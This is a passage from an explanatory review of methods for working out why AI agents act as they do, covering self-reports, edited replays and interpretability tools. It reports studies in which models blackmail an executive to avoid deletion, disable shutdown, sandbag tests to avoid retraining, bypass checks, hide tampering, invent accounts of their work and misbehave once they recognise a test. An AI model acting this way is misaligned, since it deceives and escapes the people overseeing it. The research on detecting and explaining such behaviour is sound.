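Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit in a different setting. They collected odd behaviour and mistakes that models produced on ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts and sampled again to identify what affected the behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a small program would return in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the program's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not help any of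 five predictors forecast the effects of such edits. Training the models on explanations from earlier investigations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models described effects confidently but often wrongly.

Both results can be right. In the medical cases, the explanation and the altered case concern the same short list of features, so a stated rule about age applies directly when the age changes. In the programming case, the cause was something few people would think to mention. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain the conflict, although they also tested fewer and mostly weaker models. The steps that investigators most want explained tend to be odd, like the refund, so the less encouraging result is probably the better guide for them.

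### Self-reports during an agent's run

Most of these tests use single answers, but Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, collected self-reports from agents while they used tools. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With every tool call, the agent had to describe its current state and rate how unpleasant that state was from 1 to 7.

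The agents also had a second tool. In half of the main runs, it was described as clearing "accumulated state" and resetting the system to a neutral baseline. In the other half, it was an ordinary status check. Neither tool made the task possible. Szeider reasoned that a faithful report should pass a test of semantic invariance, meaning it should stay the same when the wording around the agent changes but the agent's real situation does not.

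All four models failed. After an agent used the reset tool, its rating fell by an average of 1.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.39). The table shows the average change for each model.

| Model | After the reset tool | After the status check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The difference between the two tools was not statistically significant for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were low from the start. The tool's description seems to have mattered more than the message it returned, since the description alone reproduced the drop. In further runs, Szeider told the agents to ignore such language and report only on the task's progress. Gemini and Grok still gave lower ratings after a reset, while Opus stopped using the tool.

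This does not prove that the reports were false. Szeider compares the tool to a placebo, which can reduce a patient's pain even though it contains no medicine. Reading about a reset may have changed something inside the model that the rating then accurately reflected. The ratings also concern the agent's state, not its reasons for an action, so the experiment doesn't contradict Mayne and colleagues. But it shows that an irrelevant phrase in a tool description can alter what an agent reports about itself. An investigator could easily adapt the test to reasons by rewording an irrelevant part of the prompt and checking whether the agent takes the same action but gives a different reason.

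In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents playing poker write a short reason and commit to an action before each move. They then used fixed rules and a judge model to compare each reason with the move and with facts about the game, such as the odds. Most reasons were consistent with these in the opening round, when no shared cards were on the table. In later rounds, when the agents had more to consider, more of the reasons contained contradictions, implausible justifications or important omissions.

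This suggests that an agent's account gets less reliable as its decision gets more complicated. However, *TriEx* measures consistency rather than cause, so a stated reason can pass its check even if that reason didn't produce the move.

### Objections to the tests themselves

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. Most such tests alter the input and watch how the output changes. They see three difficulties:

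- A model can give different answers and explanations to the same input, so a single run proves little.
- A removed comma or an added "please" can change an answer, so a change in the output may have nothing to do with the reason under test.
- A model may answer from what it learned in training even after the relevant words are gone, and altered text can be unnatural enough to cause new behaviour, such as a refusal.

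These difficulties are good reasons to improve the tests, but not to give them up. Repeated sampling addresses the first, and Karvonen and colleagues drew 30 responses for each version of a prompt. For the second, an investigator can make several trivial changes to see how much the answer varies even when nothing important has changed. Mayne and colleagues reduce the third by taking their altered cases from real data. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be informative. If a model attributes its answer to certain words but gives the same answer without them, its explanation was probably wrong.

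Herrewijnen and colleagues set aside tests of whether explanations help prediction, so their argument is not a direct reply to Mayne and colleagues. They propose also judging explanations by whether they help people act, for example by raising arguments that a doctor can weigh. That standard is reasonable for advice about a diagnosis. It is less useful after an agent has made a payment, when the shop needs to know what produced the payment. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

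### How to question an agent

The wording of a question can lead an agent to defend its action. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), researchers asked three models to explain another agent's actions, all of which were wrong. The models justified the action in 16 to 19 of 20 cases, for instance as a way to save costs. These models were not explaining their own actions, and at least two of them are old, but "explain why this was the right decision" is a bad question for any model.

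Asking about "you" adds another bias. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict how often they would do things such as drop a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". When the models saw the exact test items, their predictions under the two wordings correlated about equally well with their actual behaviour (0.24 and 0.28). But models predicted less harmful behaviour when the question was about themselves. The difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when they saw the exact test items and 0.15 when they saw only a description of the situation. The study concerns future behaviour, not reasons for a past step, but a less personal wording is still worth trying because it takes no extra work.

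For the refund agent, an investigator might use these questions:

| Question | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "What led to a refund here and not a tracking update?" | Names the alternative without implying that the refund was right or wrong |
| "What might lead an AI agent in this position to issue a refund?" | Gives the agent less reason to defend itself |
| "What small change to this conversation would have led to a tracking update?" | Produces a prediction that the investigator can test |
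| "Without the note about high scores, would there still have been a refund?" | Checks a particular suspicion |

Some evidence supports asking the third question. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models were better at proposing edits to a text that changed their own decisions. When prompts guided the models with a rationale, the edits were smaller and closer to the evidence people would have picked, but they changed the decision less often. It is therefore better to ask for the change directly than to ask for a good reason first.

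The fourth question is leading, so the investigator should also ask it about something irrelevant, such as the note that the customer likes short replies. If the agent says yes to both, as Qwen3-8B did with the hints, its answers are not evidence about either. Each question should go to a fresh copy of the transcript, because otherwise the agent would read its first answer before giving the second.

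Repeating each question several times shows how stable the answer is, but a stable answer can still be wrong. The self-predictions that Blandfort and Pawar collected were consistent across attempts but revealed little about the particular model. It is also useful to give a different model the same transcript and questions. If it gives the same reason, the agent may have inferred that reason from the transcript, as the other model did. The other model may be wrong too. When Karvonen and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 why two Qwen models had agreed with a user's opinion, it attributed the agreement to that opinion every time, although in half the cases the models would have given the same answer without the opinion.

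The investigator should turn any reason the agent gives into a prediction before believing it. If the refund agent says it issued the refund because the parcel was late, it would be expected to issue no refund when the parcel is on time, and to still issue one when the parcel is late but the note about high scores is removed. The investigator can check both predictions by replaying the conversation with those changes.

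## Testing an explanation by replaying the situation with changes

If the memory entry about high scores led the refund agent to issue a refund, the agent should issue refunds less often without that entry. An edited replay tests this directly. The investigator returns the agent to a point before the step, changes one feature of the situation, and lets the agent continue many times.

Attribution scores also involve removing text, but they measure the probability of the exact wording of one recorded action. In a replay, the agent writes new reasoning and chooses a new action, so a refund counts however the agent words it. The agent may also do something the investigator hadn't considered, such as asking the customer a question. The drawback is that every replay is a fresh run, and a reliable comparison can take a hundred or more runs for each version.

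### Measuring the effect

Suppose the agent takes the action in $k_0$ of $n_0$ unedited replays and in $k_1$ of $n_1$ edited ones. The effect of the edit is the difference between the two rates:

$$\hat\Delta = \hat p_0 - \hat p_1, \qquad \hat p_0 = \frac{k_0}{n_0}, \quad \hat p_1 = \frac{k_1}{n_1}.$$

The unedited replays are necessary because the original run is only one sample. If the agent issues no refund in an edited replay, it might not have issued one in an unedited replay either.

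In an invented example, the agent issues a refund in 40 of 100 replays with the memory entry and in 12 of 100 without it. The effect is 28 percentage points. The usual 95% interval is

$$\hat\Delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{n_0}+\frac{\hat p_1(1-\hat p_1)}{n_1}} = 0.28 \pm 0.115,$$

or about 16 to 40 points. The entry almost certainly matters, but its true effect could be more than twice as large at one end of the interval as at the other. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many replays.

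Of every 40 refunds the agent issues with the entry, at most 12 would have happened without it, so at least 28 depended on it. If these rates are accurate, the refund that prompted the investigation had at least a 70% chance of depending on the entry.

The formula works badly when an action is very rare or very common. If the agent issues a refund in none of 20 replays, the formula gives a rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. Wilson intervals avoid this problem, and for 0 of 20 the interval runs from 0 to 16%. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues report Wilson intervals for individual rates in their investigation of several worrying actions by language models.

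An investigator who tries many edits will also find some effects by chance. Out of 20 edits that make no difference, about one will appear significant at the 95% level. This matters more as the search becomes automated. *Prism Automating Science of Evals Research* describes a system of four agents that propose hypotheses, edit a test scenario, run each version and compare the results. A promising edit from such a search needs a fresh round of replays.

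### Reading first, then editing

*Model Incrimination*, since retitled *Model Forensics*, proposes a two-step protocol. The investigator first reads the chain of thought to form hypotheses about why the agent acted as it did, then tests them by changing the prompt or the environment. The paper applies the protocol to six settings in which agents did something worrying.

An unfaithful chain of thought can still help investigators form a hypothesis, because a hypothesis only has to be worth testing. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that even with a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions about an agent, investigators would still need readable reasoning to work out which questions to ask.

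The second step works best when rival hypotheses predict different results from the same edit. In one of Singh and colleagues' cases, a model read a note from a previous instance of itself, took an easy maths test, and then had to say whether it had noticed anything suspicious. In the note, the earlier instance explained that it had replaced the original questions with trivial ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. DeepSeek R1 concealed the replacement in 46.9% of runs.

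Concern about weapons was an obvious explanation for why R1 concealed the tampering, but remarks in its reasoning, such as "we must be consistent with the previous instance's actions", suggested that it was trying to stay consistent with the previous instance. The researchers therefore changed the source of the tampering from a previous instance to a whistleblowing developer and kept the reason the same. If concern about weapons were the main cause, R1 should have concealed the tampering about as often as before, but the rate fell to 7.4%. In other models, the rate fell by half at most.

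R1 expressed doubt about the note in 12.2% of runs when the note came from itself and 16.6% when it came from a developer. This difference in trust is too small to explain the result. The researchers also checked that R1 understood the question. When the note said that the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun, R1 concealed the tampering in only 1 of 86 runs.

Singh and colleagues conclude that R1 was mainly trying to stay consistent with its earlier self. That seems right for this note, but the note ended with an appeal for understanding, and removing that sentence made R1 conceal the tampering much less often. R1's tendency to stay consistent may be weak without such encouragement.

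### An agent that avoided work

*Model Incrimination* used the protocol to study why Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI, takes shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to improve a software library's type checking, which automatically finds places where the code uses the wrong kind of data. The agent had to set up a check that runs before every commit (a saved change to the code), add a small marker file, and commit that file.

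The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. The agent could fix all the errors or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13% of runs.

The agent may have left the errors alone to avoid effort, since it often remarked in its reasoning that "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work". But it also argued that its own approach was more proper than the user's, so it might sincerely have thought that it should leave them alone.

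The researchers first varied the amount of work by changing the number of errors to fix. An agent that avoids effort should use workarounds less often when there are fewer errors, and the workaround rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell. Testing a range of error counts is more convincing than comparing two versions, because a side effect of the edit could produce the same pattern only if it also grew with the number of errors. However, the result doesn't rule out a sincere misunderstanding. Someone asked to set up a check might reasonably think the job includes repairing three errors but not hundreds.

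The researchers therefore described the situation to Kimi from the outside and asked it what to do. If Kimi believed that the errors should stay, it should have answered that way at least some of the time, but it never did.

This is good evidence against a misunderstanding, but another of Singh and colleagues' cases weakens it somewhat. Kimi K2 Thinking had 15 guesses to find a secret number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30% of the time. In 76.8% of runs, it read the number from a file instead. When the researchers asked at the end of such a run whether the solution was legitimate, it said yes in 16 of 20 cases, but it never said yes when they presented the run from the outside. A model can apparently justify a shortcut in its own run that it would reject in someone else's, and the coding agent may have done the same.

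The remaining question was whether the agent knew that the user would disapprove. Researchers in model forensics call a harmful action misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and a mistake if it caused the harm without realising. They reasoned that an agent which knew it had done wrong might try to hide it, so they let the agent choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the workaround, and a broad one, which would find it. If the agent was covering up, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after a workaround than after an honest run, but it did not.

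The absence of a cover-up proves little, because the agent may have suspected a test, not understood how the choice of review affected its chances of being caught, or known that it was acting against the user's wishes but been unwilling to hide it. Kimi K2 Thinking does sometimes lie about shortcuts. After it had read the secret number from the file, the researchers told it that they had no logs and would disqualify illegitimate solutions. In 4 of 20 cases, it invented an account of a proper search.

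Newer models can break a rule knowingly and openly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 runs by rewriting its solution to pass that test, but in 70 of the 83 it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 and never explained the conflict. A check for concealment would find nothing wrong in those 70 Kimi K3 runs, even though the model knew it was violating the specification.

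The evidence supports the view that Kimi K2 Thinking has a real tendency to avoid effort. It is still unclear whether the agent knew that the user would object, and *Model Incrimination* notes that confounding factors limit confidence on this point.

### Testing the sentences in the reasoning

An investigator can also edit the agent's reasoning to help test a motive the agent has stated. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's 2025 blackmail test, in which an agent with access to a company's email learns that it faces deletion and that an executive named Kyle is having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair, and some wrote that their survival took precedence over ethics, so self-preservation looked like the motive.

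The prompt may have encouraged this, because it told the agent to analyse its situation and what that meant for its "ability to continue pursuing your goals". When Hopman and colleagues removed this instruction, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%, so the instruction caused most of the blackmail in that setting. But the edit doesn't show how the instruction had this effect. It may have made the agent think about its survival.

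Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested the reasoning more directly. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models, and measured the effect of every sentence:

1. Choose a sentence, $S_i$, and keep everything before it.
2. Have the model write that sentence and everything after it again, 100 times. Each new continuation is called a rollout.
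3. Keep the rollouts in which the new sentence, $T_i$, has a clearly different meaning from the old one.
4. Compare how those rollouts end with how they end when the original sentence stays in place.

A judge model sorted the endings into six types, ranging from explicit blackmail to accepting the situation. If $A$ is the ending with the original sentence and $A'$ the ending without it, the sentence's importance is

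$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

The sign $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero if they are identical.

By this measure, all kinds of sentences were about equally important. One reason is that models often repeat an idea. If the researchers remove a sentence about survival, the model may write a similar one three sentences later, and the rollout then says little about reasoning without that idea. Macar and colleagues therefore used a stricter version, which counts only rollouts in which the idea never returns:

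$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big].$$

They also counted how many times they had to intervene before an idea stayed away, which they called its resilience.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four interventions. Removing them barely changed the ending, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two possible endings, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to the blackmail rate changing from 50% to roughly 53%. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, mattered more.

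Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation does not meaningfully drive the blackmail, but their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that writing about self-preservation makes little difference. The threat of deletion was still in the prompt and could have influenced the model even when the model didn't write about it. *Propensity Inference* (2026) edited the situation instead and found that threats to the agent and conflicts over its goals both made unsanctioned behaviour more common. The scenarios and models were different, but the two results can both be true, because an agent may react to a threat even if what it writes about survival has little to do with its decision.

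Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in the original blackmail tests, so the rates describe older models, but the method is still useful. *Thought Branches* also tested the effect of inserting sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternative options into the reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. When the researchers instead resampled the model at that point until it wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail disappeared. Models often ignored or quickly overrode text they would not have written themselves. Some earlier studies altered reasoning by hand, so they may have underestimated how much the reasoning mattered.

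### Confusion or a hidden motive?

Editing the instructions can show that an apparently sinister action came from a misunderstanding. In another test, models working through maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when the instructions told them to allow it. This too looked like self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that the instructions had not made clear to the models whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown instruction had priority, the models stopped disabling the mechanism.

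Confusion is the simplest explanation here, because the original instructions conflicted. But a clearer instruction can also change the behavior of an agent that was never confused. An agent with a weak preference for staying on might act on that preference when its instructions are ambiguous but comply when they are firm.

A dispute over OpenAI's o3 involves the same difficulty. Singh and colleagues gave models ten easy arithmetic questions and a document about the test. According to the document, developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50% and would train it to forget arithmetic. Some models deliberately gave wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging. R1 did so in 60.5% of runs and o3 in 31.6%.

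R1's reasoning showed that it was often unsure whether the user wanted a high or a low score. Singh and colleagues tried two edits to remove this confusion without telling the model to do its best. In one, they deleted a sentence in the prompt about seeing whether the model could be deployed, made the document longer, and marked the section on consequences as being for developers only. In the other, they moved that section into a list of past changes, with a note that the policy still applied but that the model was not supposed to see it. With these edits, sandbagging fell to 4.2% in R1 and to zero in o3. They wrote that ambiguous instructions fully explained the behaviour of both models, although they were less confident about o3, whose full reasoning they couldn't read.

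An earlier study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, had tested o3 much more extensively, and one of its co-authors objected to this conclusion. The argument that followed centered on three points.

The critic first noted that o3 kept sandbagging until the instructions against it became very explicit. Singh's team replied that this fits either explanation, because more explicit instructions could gradually clear up confusion or outweigh a wish to be deployed.

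The critic's second point was that o3 sandbagged only when a high score would mean losing its chance of deployment or its knowledge, not when the developers would merely update a spreadsheet. The critic argued that a confused model would have been confused in both cases. Singh's team answered that the prompt began with a statement that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. A document about withholding deployment for high scores contradicted that statement, but one about updating a spreadsheet did not. They asked for the same comparison without the statement.

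The critic had data from 200 samples for each version. Without the sentence about deployment, the original consequences still reduced o3's accuracy by 10.6 points with a minimal prompt and by 9.9 points with a prompt that described a test of its capabilities. Even when the prompt asked for maximum performance, the threat of losing knowledge reduced accuracy by 14.4 points and the threat of not being deployed reduced it by 5.1. All four reductions were statistically significant. Unrelated consequences, such as a change in European regulation, had no significant effect with any of the prompts. Singh's team accepted that this answered their objection.

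The critic and Singh's team did not settle the last point, how much the two original edits proved. The critic thought that some combination of edits will make almost any misbehaviour disappear, so its disappearance is weak evidence of confusion. He added that models are good at persuading themselves that the user wanted whatever they were going to do. Singh's team replied that they had not searched for edits that worked, but had designed both for R1 to remove only confusion, and had then tried them once on o3.

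The critic's position on o3 is better supported, because he claimed only that part of the sandbagging came from avoiding the consequences. The additional data support that claim, though the size of that part is unknown. Singh's team withdrew the statement that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour and said they hadn't investigated o3 rigorously. Their conclusion about R1 is stronger, because its readable reasoning and both edits support the same explanation, but they agreed that R1 should be tested with the same comparison of consequences. An edit that removes a behaviour shows that the edited feature was necessary in that setting. To show that a particular motive was absent, an investigator also has to vary what the agent would gain or lose.

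### When edits go wrong

An edit can fail to change what the investigator wanted to change. Before finding the edits that worked on R1, Singh and colleagues tested a simpler one, a sentence saying that the goal was to measure the model's maximum mathematical ability. R1 still sandbagged in 34.9% of runs, and its reasoning showed why. It often mentioned the new sentence and then treated the document's warning as more important. Someone who looked only at the rates might have concluded that confusion was a minor cause.

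An edit can also change more than the factor being tested. In the secret-number task, the researchers replaced the serious capability-test description with a casual guessing game, to see whether the pressure of being tested led Kimi K2 Thinking to cheat. Cheating fell from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the casual wording also made the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which encourages looking for the file. The effect of the pressure may therefore be larger than the 20-point drop. In both cases, reading the reasoning from the edited runs revealed the problem.

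A strong cause can hide a weaker one. In another of Singh and colleagues' settings, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money. It found a legal review showing that the company's main client was a security agency in Myanmar that used the product to monitor an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the agent added a warning to the email.

| Edit | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
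| Remove the ethical problem | 35% |
| Remove the statement that people rarely check the logs | 51% |
| State that investors face no risk | 54% |
| Change the company's own country from Myanmar to Sweden | 59% |

Changing only the country made no significant difference. But after the researchers removed the ethical and legal problems and a line about misleading investors, the agent gave a warning in 19% of runs when the country was Myanmar and 3% when it was Sweden. Testing features one at a time would have missed this effect, just as leave-one-out misses a cause that appears twice in the history.

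The same case shows why an investigator should vary more than the suspected cause. Ethical concern had the largest effect in the table, which suggests that the agent objected to surveillance. But when the researchers changed only the recipient of the email, the agent gave a warning in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 29% when writing to a reporter and 11% when writing to landlords. An agent that wanted to expose the surveillance should have been keen to tell the reporter. This agent seems to have been protecting people who were about to make a decision without knowing the facts.

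### Where to restart, and what the agent sees

The result of a replay depends on where it starts. Kimi K2.5 cheated at the secret-number task in 6 of 99 runs. Singh and colleagues took the first paragraph of reasoning from one of those six runs and had the model continue from it. The model then cheated in 25 of 29 runs, although the paragraph only discussed the task and its rules. Both rates are correct for their starting points, and the difference between them shows that much of the decision depended on how the reasoning happened to begin.

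Text that comes after a cause can also preserve its influence. Macar and colleagues gave a model exam questions with a misleading hint and selected 40 chains of thought in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small steps in the reasoning, so deleting the hint but keeping the reasoning that followed would have understated its effect.

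Earlier misconduct in the transcript may bias a replay. If an agent has already disabled one test and the investigator restarts it just before it disables a second, it sees the first act as its own. R1's tendency to stay consistent with an earlier instance suggests that this could make the second act more likely, regardless of the original motive. It is safer to restart the agent at several points, including one before the first questionable step, and compare how often it disables tests from each.

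Replays also need tool results. The investigator can reuse the recorded results as long as the agent makes the same calls as in the original run. But in an edited replay, the agent may make a new call, such as looking up an order record that nobody saved. Running that call on the live system could return changed data or, for some calls, have real effects, such as sending a payment. A language model can generate a plausible result instead, but that result may be tidier than a real one or contain details that reveal that it is simulated. The unedited replays should use the same simulator so that the comparison is at least fair.

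An agent that notices something artificial may behave differently from one that believes the situation is real. Singh and colleagues distinguish between an agent that merely notices that the setting looks like a simulation and one that works out what the test is measuring and adjusts its behaviour. They consider the first less serious because the agent has no clear idea how to influence the result. In the investor email, Kimi K2.5 voiced such suspicions in fewer than 10% of runs, and it gave warnings about equally often whether or not it did. This comparison covers only suspicions that the agent wrote down.

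It can be hard to tell which form is present. OpenAI found that a model late in reinforcement learning reasoned so elaborately about tests and graders that researchers struggled to say whether it believed it was in an alignment test. Suspicion might also make an agent behave either better or worse. Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes recognised which misdeed a test was designed to detect and then committed it on purpose. An edit can also change how suspicious the agent is, for example by making the situation less believable, and this change in suspicion may then cause part of the measured effect.

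## Looking for the reason inside the model

Edited replays can show that an agent acts differently when its situation looks like a test, but not whether it suspected a test in a run where it never wrote so. Evidence from inside the model may indicate that it represented something it did not say. An investigator can then change that representation and see whether the action changes.

Between reading words and producing them, a language model works with long lists of numbers called activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). It computes one list for each token at each layer. Some activations carry intermediate results that never appear in the text. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example of (3 + 4) × 2. A model that answers this without writing any steps would naturally represent seven somewhere, although seven is in neither the question nor the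 answer. Similarly, the refund agent might represent the high scores while it chooses the refund but write only about the late parcel.

Four tools do most of the reading.

| Tool | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One activation | Computes a weighted sum, with weights learned from labelled examples | A score for one concept that the investigator chose |
| Template lens | One activation | Compares it with the activations that typically come just before each word on a list | A ranking of the words |
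| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | A trained copy of the model describes it | A few short paragraphs |
| Attribution graph | One prompt and the model's output | Estimates how much each internal feature contributed to later features and to the output | A diagram of the computation |

### Probes and the prediction of failure

If $h$ is an activation, a linear probe computes

$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

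where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from examples. To build a probe for test awareness, an investigator could collect activations from prompts that announce a test and from similar prompts that don't, and fit the weights that best separate them. Probes are cheap enough to run on every token, but each one measures only the concept it was built for.

*From Actions to Understanding* applied probes to agents in ScienceWorld and AlfWorld, which simulate science experiments and household tasks in text. The researchers scored each step with a reward model, then used the scores and conformal prediction, a statistical method for controlling how often labels are wrong, to label the step's activations as successful or failing. Linear probes could separate the two groups, and the directions they found matched the task outcomes. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that pushing activations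 in the "successful" direction improves performance.

This work predicts outcomes but doesn't explain the agent's choices. Suppose an agent has to heat an egg but opens the fridge instead of going to the microwave. The probe might flag the step as likely to fail, but it could give the same warning for any other bad step, so it doesn't explain why the agent chose the fridge. Pushing the agent towards success wouldn't explain the choice either, even if the agent then went to the microwave. An investigator would need a probe for a possible reason, such as a belief that the egg is still in the fridge. Like failure diagnosis, the success signal is more useful for deciding which step to examine.

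### Reading activations as words

The template lens starts from words instead of labels. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built it in three steps:

1. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that ended just before the word would naturally appear.
2. The researchers ran the model on the passages and averaged the activations at the final position, which gave a typical activation $\mu_w$ for each word.
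3. They subtracted the average over the other words and adjusted for the directions in which activations vary a lot anyway.

The result is one vector per word,

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. To read a new activation, an investigator computes $t_w \cdot h$ for every word and looks at the highest scores.

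Gurnee and colleagues designed the template lens to extend their main tool, the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens estimates how a small change in an activation would affect what the model writes from that point on, averaged over a thousand texts. It can produce only single tokens, so in the blackmail test it produced the fragment "black" where the template lens produced "blackmail".

These readouts can help distinguish explanations that fit the same behaviour. In the test where Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results, the Jacobian lens ranked "fake", "injection" and "fraud" near the top at a position inside the planted text. This supports Anthropic's explanation that the model took the text for an attack, but the researchers do not report removing those concepts to see whether the response changed.

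The template lens scores a few words highly on many texts where they have no apparent relevance, and its developers deleted those words from the list. In early layers, the readout sometimes shows the model's eventual answer and misses the concepts that led to it. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) independently tested the lens on 2,400 prompts whose answers depend on an unstated phrase. For example, to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, a model has to get from "black hole" to "event horizon". Averaged over five open models, the template lens ranked the unstated phrase in its top ten for 21.7% of prompts, compared with 36.6% and 54.5% for two versions of the paper's own method. A concept's absence from the readout is therefore weak evidence that the model did not represent it.

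A readout's performance may also vary between models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the logit lens, an older and simpler readout, beat the Jacobian lens at every layer of GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Those models are tiny, and Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large ones, so the result has little bearing on current agents. It is still a good reason to test a readout on prompts with known intermediate concepts before relying on it for an unfamiliar model.

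### Descriptions in full sentences

A natural language autoencoder produces a description instead of a list of words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description, $z$. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error

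$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructed activation. The finished autoencoders recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

An investigator doesn't have to guess the right concept in advance, which is an advantage over probes. But the formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true. They are readable largely because the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. These summaries were guesses, based on the original text, about what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training on them introduces unknown biases.

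The descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text. An investigator mostly wants claims about what the model was considering, and there is nothing to compare those claims with.

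A description can also be accurate but add nothing to what the transcript already shows. The researchers used the descriptions to look for unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts also showed such signs, but both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions probably reflected the topic. Anthropic raises the same concern about its readings of Claude Mythos 5 in a security test, where "building a justification for continuing" may just describe the text the model was writing.

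Better evidence came from rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise. This suggests that the measure tracks something real, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

### Why the agent reported 491

An attribution graph traces how a model produced a particular output. To build one, researchers break the model's activations down into features, patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and use gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affected later features and the output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and found, for example, that features for possible rhyming words were already active before the model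 began writing the line that would end in the rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a graph to check an explanation of an agent's action. They had Claude Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different number.

The descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had gone back to that number. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

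The attribution graph supported the first part of this account. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem. The final answer drew on the tool's output, but more strongly on this early result. This explains well why the model answered 491 and not 492, at least in this one transcript. It doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the conflict, which is probably the more important question for someone who relies on the agent's reports.

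In a similar case from Gurnee and colleagues' work, a word found inside the model could easily be mistaken for evidence of deceit. Opus 4.6 again replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so. The Jacobian lens ranked "hiding" highly as the model called the tool, but the wrong output had not come back yet, so there was nothing to hide. The researchers attribute the word to the instructions, which had described tool calls as private.

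### Changing an activation

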